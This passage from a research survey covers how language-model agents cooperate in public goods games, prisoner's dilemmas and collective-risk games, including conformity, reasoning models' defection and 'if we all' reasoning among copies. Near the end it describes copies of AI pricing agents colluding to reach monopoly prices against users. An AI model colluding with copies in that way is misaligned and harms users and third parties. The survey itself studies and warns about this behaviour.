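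The evidence is limited because each of six settings was run only once, for ten meals. Three of the four available strategies always cooperated, and the fourth cooperated permanently after its first punishment. Punishment could therefore have produced cooperation even if no agent had copied another.

Cooperation on networks can also be higher when agents copy their neighbours. *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, by de Curtò and de Zarzà, models 40 agents that play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent adjusts its tendency to cooperate through Fermi copying of neighbours, learning from its own payoffs and advice from a language model. Cooperation peaked at 80 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when the language model alone determined the adjustments. But the version with only the language model lacks both copying and learning from payoffs, so the comparison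 cannot show which of the two raised cooperation.

### Copying the majority

Agents may also copy what most others do, regardless of what it earns. Suppose 19 members of a group of 20 contribute to a public good and one does not. An agent that copies the highest earner stops contributing, while one that copies the majority continues. If 19 defect and one contributes, both kinds of agent defect. Majority copying therefore preserves whichever behaviour is already common, so it can sustain cooperation but not start it.

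Language models copy majorities, though how often depends on the model and the task. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks by showing them a unanimous wrong answer from others. Larger and more accurate models conformed less. Models that could solve more than 70 per cent of the problems on their own conformed about 10 per cent of the time when they answered directly, and about 5 per cent when they reasoned first. By comparison, people conformed 32 per cent of the time in Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the lengths of lines.

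Adding peers does not necessarily increase the pressure to conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested conformed, but often no more with ten peers than with five. They conformed readily when the peers' answer was close to their own and hardly at all when it was far from it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 per cent of agents privately opposed a policy. Between 55 and 65 per cent conformed in groups of 10 to 40, with no clear trend as group size increased. But their prompts told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so their conformity was partly obedience to an instruction.

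Even a mild tendency to conform can matter if each agent adds to the signal that the next one sees. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies agents whose recommendations make an option look more popular to later agents. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that agents with more connections agree faster, but may also spread confident errors. In a network with one agent at the centre, the result depends heavily on that agent's competence.

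These experiments mostly concern opinions, recommendations or questions with a correct answer. They do not show whether agents would follow a majority when doing so lowers their own payoff, as it would if the majority were contributing to a public good.

### Models that reproduce human behaviour

A language model trained on human writing may cooperate because people do, or because people write that one should. It might not imitate high earners, since people in experiments also match what their partners do and learn from their own earnings.

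There is little direct evidence of how training on human behaviour affects cooperation. In the public goods experiments of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models tended to cooperate more at first when prompted in English than in Vietnamese. One suggested explanation is that English prompts more strongly activate ideas about fairness and reciprocity learned in training. Gupta and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a standard game and retrieve a strategy from its training data, so they did not tell their agents the payoff formula.

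Models can also respond to details that should make no difference. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, varying only the size of the penalties, the language and the agents' personas. Multiplying all penalties by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models.

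When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. Willis and colleagues checked that Collective strategies cooperated more than Selfish ones in their games, but the same prompts might not produce the same behaviour in a game with different units.

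## Language-model agents that reason about alternatives: "if I alone" and "if we all"

Before it acts, a language model can write out the consequences of each option. Whether this makes it more cooperative depends on which alternative it considers. In counterfactual updating, an agent considers what would have happened if it alone had acted differently. With the *universalised counterfactual*, it considers what would have happened if everyone like it had done so. In a public goods game that is a social dilemma, reasoning about its own choice alone favours keeping the money, while reasoning about everyone like it favours contributing.

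### Reasoning models that contribute less

Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four such models with counterparts that answer directly. In the public goods game, four players each had 100 points to contribute or keep, and the return factor was 2. Each model played 100 one-off games of each kind.

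| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The first three pairs are separate models that may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude pair is the same model with its thinking mode off or on, and the drop was small. But when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. In one trial, the model worked out the consequences of cooperating, then those of defecting, and compared them. It ended with a step about ensuring its self-interest, although the prompt had not given it a goal.

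Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o players gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1 players gained 740. These figures appear to be each group's combined net gain, which would be 4,000 if everyone always contributed. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. A user who copied the higher earner in a mixed group would therefore choose o1 and lower the group's earnings.

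Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round, with a return factor of 1.6. In every round, each player also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
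|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models. All of them contributed less on average than the other four, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

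The models' explanations suggest that they compared different alternatives. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is correct for a player who acts alone, since each token contributed in a group of seven returns only 0.23 to its owner. Llama argued that a large contribution would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. Leaving rewards aside, that is false if Llama alone contributes more, but true if all seven players do, because each then gets back 1.6 for every token. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

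In *CoopEval*, recent models defected nearly every time in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The instructions may explain part of the difference from Li and Shirado's results, because models in *CoopEval* were told to maximise their own points and those in Li and Shirado's study were not. A longer record of past rounds can also reduce cooperation. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning, and its cooperation rate fell from 87 per cent with no record to 25 per cent with a record of 80 rounds. Gemma 3 12B stayed at almost 100 per cent.

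Reasoning about one's own payoff can also support cooperation when the rules reward cooperating. On a scale from 0 per cent (the payoff from universal defection) to 100 per cent (the payoff from universal cooperation), the models in *CoopEval* averaged 7 per cent in one-off games, 59 per cent when they met the same partner repeatedly, and 80 per cent when they could sign contracts that paid for cooperation. Their most common reasons for cooperating were self-interested. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that reasoning models gave more weight to their partner's strategy than other models did. These models' reasoning was still about what they would earn if they alone acted differently, but it included their partner's later response.

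### Knowing which option pays without choosing it

A model that can work out the better option may still not choose it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in 3,950 collective-risk games, a type of threshold game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p.

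An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20, and if nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40 × (1 − p). Contributing is better for the group only if p is above one half. The same threshold applies to one player whose five partners each contribute 20, because the group then misses the target without that player's share. With such partners, "if I alone" and "if we all" reasoning both lead a player to contribute nothing at low risk and 20 at high risk.

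The models did not follow this pattern. When six copies of the same model played together, all models except Grok contributed about 20 at every risk level above zero.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
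| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

The last two columns cover all 11 risk levels, from zero to certain catastrophe. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok kept contributing after the target had been met. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups narrowly failed. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent, and in none when it was 10 per cent.

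Although a very cautious player might contribute 20 even at low risk to be sure of keeping the rest, caution cannot explain contributions at zero risk, when there is no loss to prevent. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default. It persisted when they removed moral language and hints about equal shares from the prompt.

Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered had a larger effect. At zero risk, Claude's contributions fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. But both still contributed about 20 when the risk was 10 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10 per cent and 20.1 at 90 per cent.

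Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, outside the game, whether contributing and reaching the target would earn more than keeping everything and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed nearly the same.

The models also played with five scripted partners, and none consistently chose the best reply. They played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best reply was the equal share they usually contributed. When all five partners contributed nothing, the target was out of reach and every unit was wasted, but all five models still contributed. Qwen contributed 12.1 units, and Grok 11.1, after the target had become impossible even if everyone gave the maximum. Arithmetic errors may explain some of these contributions, because the models had to add up the pool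 themselves.

These results suggest that being able to calculate counterfactual payoffs does not make a language model a counterfactual learner. Most of the models tested were small or had no reasoning mode, so larger reasoning models may act more consistently on what they calculate.

### Which model spreads when users copy success

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from mixed groups to simulate what happens if successful models spread by the Fermi rule (β = 1) with rare mutations. Groups always had 6 players, and the population had either 6 or 30.

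In the population of 6, all agents play in the same group, so the agent that contributes least earns the most. Qwen therefore spread furthest. When the risk was 90 per cent, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time after selection, compared with 76 per cent if a model had been chosen at random.

Suppose five Gemini players contribute 20 units each and one Qwen player contributes 18. The pool is 118, so the group fails. At a risk of 90 per cent, Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 units and each Gemini player 2.0. If Qwen had contributed 2 more, all six would have kept 20. By stopping early, Qwen loses an expected 17.8 units but still ends up ahead of the others, so imitators copy it. This is the same kind of spite as in the Cournot markets, although Qwen seems to stop only because it is the last round.

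In the population of 30, imitators can also observe groups of only Gemini players, who keep 20 each. At risks of 50 and 90 per cent, selection then favoured Gemini, which contributed almost exactly the equal share. This shift to Gemini occurred once the population reached seven or eight. At a risk of 10 per cent, Qwen spread furthest in both populations.

The larger population helped here because the groups stayed the same size, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups. Population size also affects which mixtures of models form and how easily one takes over, so the effect does not come only from whom imitators can observe. The winners stayed the same under stronger selection, but changed under weak selection and when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models.

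### When copies play each other

Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. They receive the same input and use no randomness, so they always act alike. Either both cooperate and earn 2 each, or both defect and earn nothing. For either copy, the question "what if I alone had cooperated?" is about an outcome that cannot occur.

The idea that similar players should reason in this way is older than language models. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, trace it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued that two rational players in a symmetric game will choose the same action. They will therefore both cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each a higher payoff than mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter independently made the argument for many players and called this reasoning *superrationality*.

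The economist John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium* extends the idea to players who contribute different amounts. In this equilibrium, no player would want everybody to raise or lower their contributions by the same proportion. A fisher with a large boat therefore asks what would happen if every boat fished 10 per cent more, rather than if every boat caught as much as theirs. Unlike superrationality, this does not require players to believe that others will reason the same way. It can also describe people who think it is fair to act only as they would want others to act.

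Sasidevan and Sinha's own version, *co-action*, assumes that the players choose the same probability of cooperating, p, but then randomise separately. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating alone and T for defecting alone. Each player then chooses the p that maximises

p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the answer is full cooperation if S + T is at most 2R, as in the first section's game. Otherwise it is

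p = (S + T − 2P) / [2(S + T − R − P)].

One of the repeated-game examples had payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, −1 for cooperating alone, 9 for defecting alone and 0 for mutual defection. Co-action recommends cooperating with probability 0.8. The players then earn 3.2 on average, slightly more than the 3 from always cooperating, because their payoffs total 8 when only one of them cooperates and 6 when both do.

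### The objection that one choice does not cause another

The standard objection is that a player controls only its own action, so in the first section's game, defecting still gives it a higher payoff whatever the partner does. According to Sasidevan and Sinha, the game theorist Ken Binmore objected that Rapoport and Hofstadter rule out the outcomes in which players act differently, which turns two separate decisions into one collective decision. Co-action allows those outcomes to happen by chance, but it still assumes that neither player can change its probability of cooperating independently, so the objection applies to it too.

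A choice can be evidence about another choice without causing it. If two programs have made the same decision in every previous game, one program's decision to cooperate is a good reason to expect the other to cooperate too. An agent following *evidential decision theory* takes such evidence into account, while one following *causal decision theory* considers only what its action causes, and so defects. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

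*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes the reply. It studies agents that are uncertain about both their environment and their own behaviour, and consider simpler worlds more likely. A world with several similar agents is simpler to describe than one in which each agent is different. The paper proves that such an agent always treats its own behaviour as carrying some information about its environment, including any other agents in it. This can support forms of cooperation that are impossible in a Nash equilibrium.

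Developers can avoid much of the dispute. A developer who decides how a program will behave causes the behaviour of every copy. By causal reasoning, the developer should therefore choose a program that cooperates with its copies, at least if the developer cares about what all of them earn. The dispute remains for a single copy that is already running and decides for itself.

### Players who are only partly similar

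Most agents fall somewhere between identical and completely independent. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describe this range with a number b. An agent considering a switch of action assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b. At b = 0, the agent asks "what if I alone?", and at b = 1, it asks "what if we all?"

Suppose both players defect in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, and one of them considers cooperating. It would earn 2 if its partner switched too and −1 if not, so it expects

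2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1.

Continuing to defect earns 0, so cooperating is better if b exceeds one third. In the stag hunt from the first section, a hare hunter should switch to the stag if b exceeds 0.75.

In a public goods game with contributions of 1, the expected gain from switching to contributing is

(r/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × b) − 1.

This is the formula for cooperation in separate groups, with b in place of a, where a measured how much more often cooperators met other cooperators than defectors did. Grouping and similarity therefore affect cooperation in the same way. However, an imitator can benefit from grouping without knowing about it, while an agent must have some belief about b to act on similarity. The next table gives the gain for a return factor of 2.

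| Group size | b = 0 | b = 1/3 | b = 1 | b needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Above 0.33 |
| 100 | −0.98 | −0.32 | 1.00 | Above 0.49 |

At b = 1, everyone gains from cooperation whenever r exceeds 1, regardless of group size. Larger groups need more similarity, but the threshold never exceeds 1/r.

### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, from 0 to 100 per cent. Under the formula, with the payoffs they used, a model should cooperate when the similarity is above 50 per cent.

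Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5 or 10 lowered the theoretical threshold to 20 or 10 per cent respectively. Three of the six also played with these higher payoffs and cooperated nearly every time from scores of 10 to 30 per cent upwards. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating.

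Of the other three models, GPT-4o chose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, where it cooperated 70 per cent of the time, and it never cooperated at a score of 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. It reasoned that defection was better whatever its partner did, and that a partner who reasoned in the same way would also defect. Similarity alone does not produce cooperation, because two identical agents that both reason from "what if I alone?" will both defect.

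Some models responded to the mere mention of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told them that the scores came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how an agent decides. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when these scores were high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated the scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Wording also affected cooperation. Gemma cooperated at high similarity, but when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, it cooperated only if the difference was zero.

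Real similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to existing tests, then had the models play a game using the resulting similarity scores. The models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores came from moral dilemmas or personality questions, but about 2 per cent when they came from a difficult knowledge exam, because the models' answers to the exam differed more. The models and the game were the same, so the choice of test largely determined whether they cooperated.

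In three-player public goods games, the theoretical threshold was again 50 per cent, but only one of the five models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60 per cent.

Telling a model that it is playing against itself is no more reliable. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of different models play 20 rounds of a public goods game, and told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or the same model as itself. In the first version, three of the four models contributed more when they were told they were playing themselves if the prompt also told them to be selfish, but less if it told them to prioritise collective welfare. Long and Teplica suggest that the collectively minded models may have become wary of defection.

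Much of the increase among models told to be selfish disappeared with reworded prompts. In groups of four real copies, the results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more under its own name when told to prioritise mutual benefit, but showed no significant difference when told to be selfish. When told to be selfish, Llama 4 contributed less under its own name and Qwen3 contributed more.

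### "What if everybody does this?"

A designer can also put the question "what if we all did this?" into the prompt. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this in GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a stock of fish. Even the best model of the time prevented collapse in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

Suppose five fishers share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after fishing doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If each catches 10 tonnes, the stock recovers fully. If one fisher catches 12 instead, it grows back to 96 tonnes, but if all five catch 12, it grows back to only 80. Asking "what if we all?" therefore shows a harm to the group that looks small when a fisher asks only "what if I alone?"

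*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of the prompt, which told agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the shared resource would decrease the next month. Piatti and colleagues proposed this prompt to help agents that fail to foresee the long-term effects of their actions.

However, the prompt also gave the largest catch that the stock could sustain, so an agent might fish less because it considered what would happen if everyone acted alike, or because it now knew the safe limit. A control prompt that gave each agent the same limit without mentioning everyone else would distinguish between these explanations. The five agents in each run also used the same model, so they had a better reason to ask "what if we all?" than agents using different models would have.

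### Which question suits a deployed agent

The right question depends on how closely the other agents' decisions will follow the agent's own.

*Identical copies* should ask "what if we all?" Kundu and colleagues point out that agents sharing a model are exact copies only if they also have the same instructions and surrounding software. They must also face the same situation, and if they choose partly at random, they share a probability of cooperating, as in co-action, rather than an action.

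If only some members of a group are copies of the agent, "we" includes only the agent and those copies. When m copies in a group of N switch to contributing together, each one's payoff changes by mr/N − 1 per unit it contributes, where r is the return factor. This is a gain only if m exceeds N/r. In the public goods groups of 64 that Willis and colleagues simulated, with a return factor of 2, an agent would need at least 32 other copies of itself in its group to gain by contributing.

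Reasoning about "if we all" can also harm people outside the group. If two copies of a pricing program evaluate a price increase by assuming that both will make it, they will arrive at the monopoly price. Kundu and colleagues warn that agents could use their similarity to collude against users or third parties. In a market, a developer may therefore want each copy to evaluate a price cut as if it alone were charging less.

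*Similar models* need an estimate of b, and should cooperate only if it is clearly above the game's threshold. The best evidence would be how often the agents, with their actual instructions, have made the same choice in comparable social dilemmas. But agents that always defect agree perfectly, and this does not show that one would switch if the other did. Agreement on an exam is weaker evidence, and a score that the other agent supplies could be an attempt at manipulation.

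An agent facing a *stranger* should ask "what if I alone?", because the stranger's choice will not change with its own. An agent that wrongly treats a defecting stranger as a copy cooperates alone and earns −1 in the first section's game. If the two will meet again, the agent should include the stranger's later responses in the comparison. If they meet only once, the agent has a selfish reason to cooperate only if something outside the game, such as a contract, gives it a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting.
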